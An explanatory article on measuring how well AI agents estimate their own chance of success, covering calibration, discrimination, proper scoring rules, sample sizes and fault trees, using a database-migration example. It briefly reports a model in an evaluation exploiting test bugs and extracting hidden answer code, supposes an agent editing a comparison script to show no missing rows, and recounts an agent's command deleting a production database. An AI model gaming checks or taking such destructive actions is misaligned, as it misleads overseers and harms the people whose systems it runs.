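# How well AI systems estimate their own chance of success and their own errors

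## What does it mean for an AI to state its chance of success?

A success estimate is the probability an AI system states that its own attempt at a task will succeed, or has succeeded. Most of these systems are language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and answer in text. A language model becomes an agent when software lets it act in steps. It runs a command or opens a file, reads the result and picks its next step. Agents now take on whole procedures, which are tasks of many steps that succeed or fail as a whole. The person who hands one over would often like to know how likely it is to succeed, and the agent will usually give a number if asked. Research on whether such numbers are reliable is young. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) assembled a core of 120 papers on uncertainty in language models and agents, and found hardly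 any work on agents from before 2024.

Suppose a company asks an agent to move its customer database to a new server, a job that takes about 30 steps. The agent has to check what is on the old server, make a backup, set up the new machine, copy the tables, compare the copy with the original, point the website and the billing software at the new address, and shut the old server down. Before it begins, someone asks how the move is likely to go, and the agent answers that the move is "85% likely to succeed".

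In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, the engineer Alexey Grigorev describes a job like this that went wrong. He was moving a website to Amazon's cloud in cautious stages and planned to switch the main domain only at the end. During the move, an AI agent ran a command in Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure from a written description. The command deleted the infrastructure behind his online course platform, including the database, which he later recovered.

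### What the 85% leaves open

An AI agent's claim that it has an 85% chance of success has no definite meaning until someone specifies what counts as success, who judges it, what the agent knew when it answered, and which set of attempts should succeed 85% of the time.

It can be unclear what counts as success. When an agent moves a database, all the tables may arrive on the new server while the website stays down for six hours. The copy may lack the orders that customers placed during the copying. Or the agent may complete the move but destroy something else. Roughly this happened to Grigorev, who was moving one site and lost the database behind another.

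Whether an agent has succeeded can also depend on how it got the result. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, faced this problem when it evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR expresses ability as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. In some runs GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task ruled out, and in one case it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours when it excluded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. In the database move, an agent could similarly edit the comparison script until it reports no missing rows. A company that wants a usable estimate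 has to say beforehand whether that counts as success.

A person or a program then has to apply the definition of success. In a separate study, METR (2026) looked at patches, the code changes that agents write to fix reported faults in software, that had passed an automated grader's tests. Four maintainers, people who decide what goes into a software project, reviewed the patches without knowing who had written them and would have rejected roughly half. Their acceptance rate was on average about 24 percentage points below the automated score, even after an adjustment for their own inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and could not revise their work after comments, so the gap may well be different today. Still, an agent that gave such a patch an 85% chance of success could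 have been about right by the tests and far too optimistic by the maintainers' judgment.

The grading can also be wrong. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a simulated airline customer service benchmark in which other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 tasks. The agents' stated confidence matched their results noticeably better on the 26 clean tasks than on the full set. When the answer key is wrong, an agent that solves a task correctly and is confident in its answer is counted as overconfident.

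An agent's information state is the information it has when someone asks for its chance of success. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to predict whether it could answer a given question. For an obscure question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the model predicted an 18% chance of answering correctly. The prediction rose to 78% when they put the Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. Both numbers can be right, since each describes the chance of a correct answer given the material at hand. Information can also mislead. When they added hints to mathematical word problems, hints with wrong reasoning led to lower predictions than good hints did, but still fooled the models to some extent.

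The agent's 85% might be based on the company's one-line request, or on an hour spent reading disk sizes and software versions on both servers. It might also be based on false information. Fortune (2026) traced Grigorev's accident to a small set-up mistake on a new laptop, which left the automation with wrong information about what was real and what was safe to delete. Any estimate made from that laptop would have relied on the same wrong information, however careful the reasoning.

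The attempts are the hardest of the four to define. A single move either works or fails, and neither result confirms or refutes an estimate of 85%. The estimate can be tested only as a frequency, and it could describe two different ones. It could mean that this same move, repeated 100 times from the same starting point, would succeed about 85 times, or that about 85 of 100 similar moves would succeed. The second could be true even if 85 of those moves always worked and the other 15 always failed, so 85% can be accurate for the set without being accurate for any move in it.

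Repeated runs of the same task can have different outcomes. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, with the models' deliberate randomness switched off where possible, and agents that could solve a task often failed it on some runs. For this reason, *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) separately scores how well an agent's estimates distinguish between tasks and between attempts at the same task. After training, the agent's estimates predicted from the first step which tasks it would fail, but they were much worse at distinguishing good attempts from bad ones at the same task.

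A company can move its live database only once. To learn how often this particular move would succeed, it would have to rehearse on copies. Otherwise it must estimate the frequency from other moves, and someone has to decide which of them are similar enough. Philosophers of probability call this difficulty the reference class problem.

### From one answer to a whole procedure

The research began with single questions, for which Kadavath and colleagues distinguished two probabilities. P(True) is the probability that a given answer is correct. P(IK), short for "probability that I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, without reference to any particular answer. To find the true value of P(IK) for a question, they had the model answer it 30 times with some randomness and took the share of correct answers.

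This definition is about how often the model is right, which does not guarantee that it knows the answer. In an example that Kadavath and colleagues credit to the researcher Owain Evans, a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 could be right about 75% of the time by picking numbers at random.

A model that gives a low P(IK) to hard questions may have learned which questions are hard for everybody, and nothing about itself. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models that had the same design but different training texts. On questions that only one of the two could answer, each model gave higher probabilities to those it got right itself (46% against 41% for one model, 48% against 41% for the other). These gaps are some sign of self-knowledge, but they are small, and most of what the models had learned could have been general difficulty. The distinction may not matter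 much to the company while it uses the same agent. It matters when the company switches to a better one, because an estimate of general difficulty would stay the same even though the chance of success had changed.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, carried the idea over to agents as P(IS), "probability that I succeed". In their notation,

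P(IS) = P(an agent built on model M succeeds at task t | I),

where the bar means "given" and I is the information state: the task description, the files, a half-finished attempt, or whatever else the model has in front of it. The "self" here is a loose one. The agent that makes the estimate may have different instructions and different information from the agent that does the work, so long as both run on the same model. The formula also leaves the word "succeeds" to whoever sets the task. Kaddour and colleagues used programming tasks, where tests pass or fail, and they point out that for creative work, where quality is a matter of taste, calibration itself becomes ill-defined.

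Going from P(IK) to P(IS) changes what is being estimated, as well as the length of the job. A factual question has an answer, and the model either produces it or does not. A procedure usually has several good routes, so, as Hathidara argues, it is often unclear what it would mean for a single step to be correct, and only the final outcome can be clearly labelled a success or a failure. The agent can copy a table incorrectly in step 12, notice, and copy it again, and the move still succeeds. It can also carry out all 30 steps as planned and fail because the plan took the backup from the wrong machine. Tools and servers can also fail in ways that the model's knowledge cannot rule out. The agent therefore cannot work out its confidence in the move simply by combining its confidence in each step.

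### Before, during and after the work

Since P(IS) depends on the information state, the same procedure has a different success estimate at different moments. Kaddour and colleagues defined three.

An estimate before the work uses the task description and whatever the agent can read without changing anything. The 85% in the database example is an estimate of this kind. In experiments by Kaddour and colleagues, the agent could search the code and its history at this point but could not run or edit the code, because it might have started solving the problem and then judged its own partial solution. An estimate during the work also uses the attempt so far, and the same experiments asked for one after a quarter, a half and three quarters of the agent's steps. An estimate after the work is about a finished attempt, which has already succeeded or failed, so the probability expresses only the agent's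 uncertainty about which.

The agent sees more at each stage, so its stated chance of success might become more trustworthy, but experiments are needed to check this.

### Calibration and discrimination

Once the company has fixed the four things and collected some results, it can compare the AI's stated chances of success with the outcomes. These estimates can be good in two ways, which are easy to confuse.

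An agent is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it succeeds, so that it succeeds in 70% of the attempts to which it gives a 70% chance. Lin and colleagues trace the concept of calibration to statistical work on forecasting from the 1950s to the 1980s. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to the attempts that succeed than to those that fail.

If 30 of 100 database moves succeed, the base rate is 30%. Here are three ways an agent might have estimated their chances of success in advance.

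| Estimates for 100 moves, of which 30 succeed | Calibrated? | Discriminates? |
|---|---|---|
| 30% for every move | Yes | Not at all |
| 60% for 40 moves, of which 24 succeed; 10% for the other 60, of which 6 succeed | Yes | Fairly well |
| 90% for the 30 that succeed; 80% for the 70 that fail | No | Perfectly |

An agent that answers 30% every time is perfectly calibrated if 30% of its attempts succeed, but its answers carry no information about which attempts are more likely to work. Lin and colleagues make this point about any constant estimate equal to the base rate. A company could not use such an estimate to choose which of its databases to move first.

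The agent in the bottom row has the opposite problem. It gives 90% to every move that succeeds and 80% to every move that fails, so its average estimate is 83%, though only 30% of the moves succeed. Kaddour and colleagues define overconfidence as the mean estimate minus the base rate, which here is 53 percentage points. In their experiments, one model's reviews of finished work had a similar gap, averaging 77% against a base rate of 22%. Someone who knew this agent's habits could still use its estimates by reading 90% as "yes" and 80% as "no". This wouldn't work for the constant agent, which gives every move the same estimate. Because overconfidence is an average, an agent can score zero on it while overestimating its chances on hard moves and underestimating them on easy ones.

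In real systems, calibration and discrimination have not always improved together. Rabanser and colleagues compared 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, asking each agent for its confidence after it had finished. Calibration was noticeably better in the recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on customer-service tasks, but not on tasks that required web browsing and work with files, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors.

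### What a good estimate would be good for

The company wants the number because it has decisions to make, and they do not all ask the same thing of it.

Whether to attempt a move depends on the stakes. If a successful move is worth $10,000 to the company and a failed one costs it $50,000, the move is worth attempting only if its chance of success is above about 83%. At a true 85% the company gains $1,000 on average, but at a true 80% it loses $2,000. This decision requires good calibration, because an AI that states 85% when the true chance is 80% would lead the company to attempt a move it should decline. If the company instead has twenty databases to move and enough engineers to supervise only five of the moves, it needs discrimination, because it has to choose which five to supervise.

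Once work has begun, if the estimate fell reliably as an attempt went bad, the company could stop early or call in a person before wasting more effort. But that decision depends on more than the chance of failure, and Lin and colleagues argue that the key question is whether stepping in now would change the outcome. An estimated 60% chance of success just before the agent shuts down the old server is a good reason to pause, because waiting does little harm and the step may be hard to undo. The same estimate halfway through switching the website over may be a reason to carry on, if stopping there would leave the site with no working database.

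After the work is done, the company could use the estimate to decide what to check, accepting results with high estimates and sending the rest to an engineer. A poor estimate does the most harm here, because nobody checks the failures that came with high estimates. Rabanser and colleagues write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working alone.

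An agent needs more than a single probability to know when to ask a person and what to ask. Lin and colleagues match each source of uncertainty with a remedy. If the request is ambiguous, the agent should ask for clarification; if it lacks a fact, it should look the fact up or defer to someone who knows; if a tool is unreliable, it should repeat the query or check the result against another source. The missing 15% in the database example could come from any of these. Perhaps nobody has said whether "customer database" includes closed accounts, which the agent could settle with one question. Perhaps the agent does not know which version of the database software the new server runs, which it could quickly look up. Or the connection between the two servers may drop occasionally, in which case the company should plan to compare the tables a second time after the copy.

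## How can stated confidence be checked against results?

The company can judge how far to trust the agent's estimates by comparing them with the outcomes of many database moves, since a single outcome cannot confirm or refute an estimate of 85%. Suppose the company copies 100 different databases and has the agent move each copy to a test server. Before each move, the agent states its chance of success. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume it only ever states 90% or 50%.

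### Testing the agent on 100 moves

Before the first move, the company writes down what counts as success, such as every row arriving and the billing software working at the new address. It collects each estimate before the move starts and stores it where the agent cannot change it. An engineer or a separate program then decides whether the move succeeded. The engineer should not see the estimates, because someone who knows the agent gave a move a 90% chance of success may check less carefully for faults. The company must also count the moves that the agent abandoned, since leaving them out would make the agent look more successful than it was.

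The company then groups the moves by estimate and counts the successes.

| Stated chance | Moves | Successes | Observed success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 36 | 60% | 30 points |
| 50% | 40 | 12 | 30% | 20 points |
| All moves (average 74%) | 100 | 48 | 48% | 26 points |

A reliability diagram plots such a table, with the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed success rate on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated agent's points lie on the diagonal. This agent's points, (0.9, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.3), are both below the diagonal, so it is overconfident. Weather forecasters made the same comparison long before language models existed. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, tabulated 85 forecasts of rain. Rain fell in only half of the cases with a forecast of 80% or more, and Brier advised the forecaster to adjust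 his scale.

Over all 100 moves, the agent's overconfidence is 0.74 − 0.48 = 0.26. The expected calibration error (ECE) takes the size of the gap in each group, ignoring its direction, and weights it by the group's share of the attempts:

ECE = 0.6 × |0.9 − 0.6| + 0.4 × |0.5 − 0.3| = 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26.

The agent's overconfidence equals its ECE because it was too optimistic in both groups. If it had stated 10% instead of 50% for the 40 harder moves, it would have been too pessimistic about them, and its overconfidence would have dropped to 0.10 while its ECE stayed at 0.26. Because ECE is computed from a sample, the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) calls it "estimated" rather than "expected" calibration error. The survey also defines a maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any group, which is 0.30 here.

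None of these figures measures discrimination. For that, the company can pair every successful move with every failed one and see how often the successful move had the higher estimate. With 48 successes and 52 failures there are 2,496 pairs. In 1,008 of them (36 × 28) the success had 90% and the failure 50%. In 288 (12 × 24) it was the other way round, and in the remaining 1,200 the two estimates were equal. A tie counts as half, so

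AUROC = (1,008 + 600) / 2,496 ≈ 0.64,

which is better than guessing (0.5) and a long way from perfect (1). AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates. It would still be 0.64 if the agent had stated 51% and 50%.

An AUROC of 0.64 is hard to translate into practical terms, so the company might also calculate how much its failure rate would fall if it accepted only the moves with a 90% estimate. It would accept 60 of the 100 moves, and 40% of those failed, compared with 52% of all 100. If there were more than two distinct estimates, it could vary the cut-off and plot the failure rate among accepted moves against the share of moves accepted. Lin and colleagues list this plot, called the risk–coverage curve, among the standard ways to evaluate confidence, but point out that it doesn't account for the consequences of an agent stopping with the work half done.

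### The Brier score

The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination. For each move, the company subtracts the outcome (1 or 0) from the stated probability and squares the difference. The 36 successes at 90% contribute 0.01 each, the 24 failures at 90% contribute 0.81 each, and the 40 moves at 50% contribute 0.25 each, whatever their outcome. The total is 29.8, so the Brier score, which is the average over all 100 moves, is 0.298. Lower scores are better. Brier's original version adds the squared errors for both rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and would give 0.596 here.

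An agent that answered 48% every time would have scored 0.48 × 0.52 = 0.2496. By this measure, the agent's estimates are worse than this constant estimate, even though they contain some information about which moves will work.

A formula that Murphy published in 1973 explains how both can be true. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives it as

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

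- Reliability is the average squared gap between the stated and observed rates: 0.6 × 0.3² + 0.4 × 0.2² = 0.070. In spite of its name, a lower value is better.
- Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's success rate and the base rate: 0.6 × (0.60 − 0.48)² + 0.4 × (0.30 − 0.48)² = 0.0216. A higher value is better.
- Uncertainty is the base rate times its complement, 0.48 × 0.52 = 0.2496, and does not depend on the estimates at all.

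Together they give 0.070 − 0.0216 + 0.2496 = 0.298. Exaggerating its confidence worsens the agent's score by 0.070, while separating easier moves from harder ones improves it by 0.0216.

Siegert also shows that reliability and resolution are differences between scores. If the company replaces each 90% with the observed rate of 60%, and each 50% with the observed rate of 30%, the Brier score falls to 0.228. Reliability is how much this correction lowers the score (0.298 − 0.228), and resolution is how much lower the corrected estimates score than the constant (0.2496 − 0.228). Zhu and Ebert, writing about weather forecasts, note that such a statistical correction can always repair reliability but cannot improve resolution. The 0.228 is somewhat too optimistic, though, because the company derived the correction from the same 100 moves it used to score it. *Estimating reliability and resolution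 of probability forecasts through decomposition of the empirical score* demonstrates that this makes the achievable score look better than it is.

The constant 48% is also a debatable baseline. As Brier pointed out, nobody knows the base rate before the moves take place, but the company may have a better estimate than a constant, such as the usual success rate for databases of a given size. An agent that beats the constant may only be noticing which databases are large. Siegert recommends comparing forecasts with the best estimate that would be easily available without them. In his example, forecasts of European summer temperatures, the measured resolution fell by almost half when he changed the baseline from the long-run climate record to a simple prediction from the previous summer.

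### Why the score rewards honest estimates

Brier wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters into "playing the system", that is, into forecasting something other than what they believed. His score has this property, and the proof is short. If the true chance of success is p and the agent states q, its expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on q, and the squared term is zero only when q = p, so the agent gets its best expected score by stating the true chance.

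Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule strictly proper when forecasters can get the best expected score only by reporting what they actually believe. Some reasonable-looking rules are not strictly proper. Suppose a company penalised agents by the absolute difference between the estimate and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. An agent with a true chance of 70% would receive an average penalty of 0.42 for stating 70% but only 0.30 for stating 100%. If the company chose between agents on this score, it would favour the ones that exaggerate.

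The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to what actually happened, which is −ln q after a success and −ln(1 − q) after a failure. It differs from the Brier score mainly in how much it penalizes extreme mistakes. An agent that fails after stating 99% loses 0.98 under the Brier score, and one that fails after stating 99.9% loses 0.998. Under the logarithmic score the losses are 4.6 and 6.9, and the loss for a failure after a stated 100% is infinite. A single such failure can therefore dominate the average over a whole test, which may be what the company wants if it intends to leave moves with very high estimates unsupervised.

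| Estimates for the same 100 moves | ECE | Brier score | Logarithmic score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own (90% and 50%) | 0.26 | 0.298 | 0.868 | 0.64 |
| 48% for every move | 0 | 0.250 | 0.692 | 0.50 |
| Corrected (60% and 30%) | 0 | 0.228 | 0.648 | 0.64 |

ECE does not distinguish the constant from the corrected estimates, and AUROC does not distinguish the agent's own estimates from the corrected ones. The Brier and logarithmic scores rank all three in the same order. But a single score does not show whether a bad result came from exaggeration, which the company could correct, or from an inability to tell moves apart, which it could not. It is therefore better to also report calibration and discrimination separately.

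### Groups, small samples and wrong labels

The agent in this example states only two values. A real agent might state 62%, 71% and 88%, so someone has to decide which estimates to group together, usually in intervals such as 60% to 80%. The choice of intervals can hide errors. Suppose that 20 moves had an estimate of 61% and 16 of them succeeded, while another 20 had an estimate of 79% and 12 succeeded. The agent's estimates were 19 points too low for the first set and 19 points too high for the second. If all 40 moves are grouped together, the average estimate and the success rate are both 70%, so the errors cancel out. *Calibrate* (2022), which presents a tool for inspecting such diagrams, describes such cancellation as common in practice.

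Narrower groups avoid the cancellation but contain fewer attempts, so chance affects the result more. For example, a perfectly calibrated agent might make 100 moves, ten at each of the estimates 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%. Its true calibration error is zero, but ten moves with a 75% chance each cannot produce exactly 7.5 successes. ECE ignores the direction of each gap between the estimate and the actual success rate, so these accidental gaps don't cancel out. The measured ECE would be about 0.10 on average. With 100 moves at each estimate, it would still be about 0.03.

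In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) examined this effect with simulated data. They took the spread of confidence scores from a real image classifier, generated outcomes for which those scores were perfectly calibrated, and computed ECE a million times on samples of 200 with the usual 15 groups of equal width. ECE was consistently large, although the true calibration error was zero. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, so ECE is least reliable for the systems that should score best. Groups with equal numbers of attempts produced less bias than groups of equal width, and the best number of groups grew with the sample size. *V-ECE* (2026) instead proposes learning the correction from one part of the data and measuring the error on another. Lin and colleagues warn that the choice of groups can change which method ranks best.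 A small difference in ECE between two agents therefore means little unless both figures were calculated with the same grouping and similar numbers of attempts.

In the 100 database moves, the overconfidence is too large to be explained by chance. The agent succeeded in 36 of the 60 moves where it stated 90% confidence, which gives a plausible range of about 48% to 72% for its true success rate. If the company had tested only 10 such moves and seen 7 successes, it could not have ruled out a true rate of 90%, because an agent with that rate gets 7 or fewer successes in 10 about 7% of the time. Estimating a success rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 140 moves when the rate is near 90% and about 385 when it is near 50%, and each group needs that many moves of its own.

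These figures assume that every move is a separate piece of evidence. Ten attempts on each of ten databases provide less evidence than one attempt on each of a hundred, because attempts on the same database tend to succeed or fail together. The problem is worse when the agent gives an estimate at every step, since all the steps of an attempt share one outcome. Hathidara acknowledges that some of his error ranges are too narrow for this reason. The usual solution is to draw whole tasks at random from the results, allowing repeats, then recompute the score, and to do this many times to see how much the score varies.

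Wrong labels distort the result even in a very large test. Suppose an agent's 90% estimates are exactly right, but the grader misjudges one in ten successful moves and one in ten failed ones. The recorded success rate is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, and the agent appears 8 points overconfident. Random mistakes like these pull every group's recorded rate towards 50%, so they distort the results most for the highest and lowest estimates. A lenient grader instead raises the recorded rate. For example, if the comparison script overlooks missing rows, an overconfident agent can look well calibrated. The company can check how serious the problem is by having a second engineer regrade a sample of the moves.

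### Length as a hidden clue

The length of an attempt can make a confidence measure look better than it is. One way to measure a language model's confidence is to take the probability it assigned to its own text. That probability shrinks with every added word, so long answers automatically get low confidence. If long answers are also more often wrong, the measure will seem to predict errors even if it reflects only length. Lin and colleagues consider this an especially serious problem for agents because their attempts vary so much in length.

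Hathidara tested how well length alone predicts success, using recorded attempts by a small language model in three simulated environments: household tasks described in text, a text adventure and a web shop. A simple formula that used only the number of steps so far and the amount the model had written predicted success with an AUROC of 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, respectively. After training, the agent's stated confidence reached 0.68, 0.72 and 0.85, so it beat the formula only in the web shop. Without this comparison, the 0.72 in the text adventure would have suggested that the agent could judge its chances fairly well.

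Longer attempts are not always worse, either. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 9,374 attempts by coding agents. Among attempts by the same agent, failed ones were longer, but the relationship was often reversed when researchers compared different agents on the same task. A rule that treats longer attempts as more likely to fail could therefore work for one agent but mislead the company when it compares agents.

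### Easy tasks and good attempts

Most published AUROC figures for agents are pooled, meaning that researchers combine attempts at many different tasks and compare every success with every failure. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues use two programming tasks to show how pooling can mislead. An agent attempted each task ten times and solved the first task nine times and the second once. Suppose a predictor gives every attempt at the first task a 10% chance of failure and every attempt at the second a 90% chance, regardless of what happens in the attempt. Its pooled AUROC over the 20 attempts is 0.90. Within either task, its AUROC is only 0.5, because it gives every attempt the same score and so doesn't distinguish successes from failures.

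They express the pooled figure as a weighted average,

pooled AUROC = w × (AUROC within tasks) + (1 − w) × (AUROC across tasks),

where w is the share of success–failure pairs in which both attempts are by the same agent at the same task. With two tasks, 18 of the 100 pairs are of this kind. The share shrinks quickly as tasks are added. In a collection of 500 programming tasks with ten attempts each, it was about 0.07%. At that size, a predictor could go from pure guessing to perfection at telling apart attempts at the same task, and if nothing else changed its pooled AUROC would rise by about 0.0003.

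The effect is just as large in real data. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed about 80,000 attempts at 3,591 programming tasks by three language models. A predictor given only each model's failure rate on its other attempts at the same task reached a pooled AUROC of 0.945. Earlier studies had reported 0.85 to 0.94 for systems that monitor the agent at work. A predictor based on the first five turns of each attempt had a pooled AUROC of 0.69, but only 0.54 within tasks. The published systems may have learned more than task difficulty, but their pooled scores are not enough to show it.

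Pooling different agents causes a similar confusion. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) examines a method that predicts success from an agent's ability and a task's difficulty. The method still had an AUROC of 0.715 when every task was assigned the same difficulty, because strong agents succeed more often than weak ones.

When an agent reports its confidence at every step, Hathidara gives three reasons why a step in a successful attempt might have higher confidence than a step in a failed one: the task is easy, the attempt is going well, or the attempt is near its end. Only the second helps show how a particular attempt is going. To isolate it, he first compares only attempts at the same task, which removes the effect of difficulty, and then only steps with the same number, which also removes the effect of position. He also compares the agent's confidence with a baseline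 that uses only the step number and ranks early steps above late ones.

| Steps compared | AUROC of the agent's confidence | AUROC of the step number alone |
|---|---|---|
| Any success with any failure | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Same task | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Same task and same step number | 0.63 | 0.50 |

These results are for a small model in the household environment, before any training. In the first two rows, the step number predicts the outcome better than the agent's confidence does because failed attempts run longer, so a late step most likely belongs to a failure. The last row is designed so that the step number can't help, and its 0.63 reflects the agent's real ability to tell a good attempt from a bad one, which is modest but probably better than chance.

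Pooling steps also affects calibration. In the same experiment, about 20% of attempts succeeded, but failed attempts took so many more steps that only about 6% of all steps belonged to successful ones. An agent that stated a 20% chance of success at every step would have been right about its attempts but would have looked 14 points overconfident when the steps were pooled. Pooling early and late estimates can also hide overconfidence that appears only in the late ones, so Lin and colleagues calculate calibration separately at each checkpoint.

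Within-task comparison can use only tasks with at least one success and one failure, so the company must run each task several times and then set aside many of the results. Only 20 of Hathidara's 128 tasks had mixed outcomes, and his within-task AUROC of 0.61 for the first three steps could plausibly have been anything from 0.52 to 0.70. Which score to use also depends on the decision. A pooled score is a fair test for choosing which databases to give to the agent, because that choice depends on task difficulty. Only the within-task score is relevant when the company is deciding whether to interrupt a move that is already running.

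### How many runs a claim needs

A company may want to rely on an agent so heavily that it hopes to see no failures at all. If it sees none, it still needs to know how high the failure rate could be, as surgeons do when a new operation has not yet gone wrong. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a rule they credit to Hanley: after n operations without a complication, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the complication rate is about 3/n, provided n is above 30.

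If an agent fails with probability f, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. The upper limit on f is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05 gives f ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Thirty clean moves are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%, and the company needs about 300 to support a claim of 99% reliability. The table also gives the number of runs needed if one of them fails.

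| Claimed success rate | Runs needed with no failure | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| At least 85% | 19 | 30 |
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 |
| At least 99.9% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

An agent with a true success rate of exactly 99% will usually fail the test, because it has only about a 5% chance of getting through 300 moves without a failure. It would need a true rate of 99.9% to have roughly a three-in-four chance. One failure in 300 moves therefore means that the company needs more runs to support the claim, but it does not show that the agent's true rate is below 99%.

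The same limits apply to an agent that states 99% for some moves and lower figures for others. The company must then find about 300 moves to which the agent gave 99%. Those moves must also resemble the work the company plans to do, so 300 error-free moves of one database are very little evidence about moving another.

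## How are the sources of error in a procedure listed, and what do the lists miss?

Few companies can run 300 trial moves before a real one. A company without enough past attempts to calculate a success rate can instead list what might go wrong, give each item a probability, and combine these into an estimate for the whole move. Engineers have estimated the safety of missiles, aircraft and power stations this way since the 1960s, and an agent that supports its 85% estimate with a list of risks is doing something similar.

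### Two ways of making the list

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an engineer goes through the parts of a machine, or the steps of a procedure, writes down how each can fail and works out what would follow. In a common version, the engineer also scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the scores to decide what to fix first. Three lines of the list for the database move might look like this, with invented scores:

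| Step | Failure | Effect | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the tables | Connection drops midway | Rows are missing | 8 | 5 | 4 | 160 |
| Make a backup | Backup file is unreadable | No way back if the old data is lost | 10 | 2 | 8 | 160 |
| Redirect the billing software | One setting keeps the old address | Some customers get no bill | 7 | 3 | 6 | 126 |

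The product ranks failures but is not a probability. The dropped connection and the unreadable backup both score 160, although the first is a fairly common nuisance and the second a rare disaster. The method also considers each failure separately, so it can miss harm that only a combination of failures would cause.

A fault tree starts with the failure and works down to its causes. Bell Telephone Laboratories devised the method in 1962, and Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety* later introduced it to the managers and designers of new aircraft. NASA relied for years on failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and other methods that don't use probabilities. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the agency used fault trees more after the Challenger accident.

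The tree connects causes to a failure through two kinds of gate. An OR gate means that any one of the causes is enough to produce the failure, while an AND gate means that all of them must happen. Suppose the company decides that the database move can fail in four ways, joined by an OR gate, and that two of these ways each need a pair of events, joined by an AND gate.

| How the move fails | Events needed | Chance |
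|---|---|---|
| The agent copies the wrong set of data | It misunderstands the request (5%) | 5% |
| The copy is faulty and nobody notices | The copy has a fault (20%) AND the comparison misses it (25%) | 5% |
| Billing does not work on the new server | The software versions are incompatible (5%) | 5% |
| The company loses the old data for good | The agent damages the old server (5%) AND the backup is unusable (20%) | 1% |

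If all these events are independent, the move succeeds only when none of the four failures happens, so the chance of failure is

1 − 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 0.151,

which gives a success estimate of about 85%. The company can now see where the missing 15% comes from and what it would gain by acting. A single question about what the request covers might remove the first line, and the chance of failure would fall to about 10.7%. Making the comparison good enough to miss only 5% of faulty copies would bring it down to about 11.5%.

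In engineering, a cut set is a set of events that is enough to cause the failure. The misunderstood request is a cut set by itself, which makes it a weak point, whereas losing the old data takes two events. In an example by Ericson (1999), one cut set has four events and a probability of 1.7 in 10 million. A probability that small is credible only if the four events are independent.

### Probabilities for human mistakes

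A part such as a pump has a failure record, but many steps in a procedure depend on a person. Swain's *A Method for Performing a Human-Factors Reliability Analysis* (1963) described an early way to quantify human error in a larger system. His work led to THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), which divides a job into small actions, takes an error probability for each from a table, and adjusts it for conditions such as stress.

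HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, is quicker because it rates a whole task. One of its categories covers putting a system into a new state by following a procedure, with some checking, and has a basic error probability of 0.003. The analyst then considers conditions that make errors more likely. A shortage of time can multiply the probability by up to 11, and inexperience by up to 3. If the analyst judges that the time pressure is 40% as bad as it could be and the inexperience 50%, the result is

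0.003 × (1 + 0.4 × 10) × (1 + 0.5 × 2) = 0.003 × 5 × 2 = 0.03.

The two percentages are judgments that have changed the answer tenfold. The tables also describe people, so a company that wanted one for its agent would have to build it from records of the agent's work, and might have to start again when it switched to a new model.

### Errors that agents make

Some branches in the tree need special care when an agent does the work. If the request is ambiguous, later checks may not catch a misreading. An agent that takes "customer database" to exclude closed accounts will leave them out of both the copy and the comparison, and report that everything matches.

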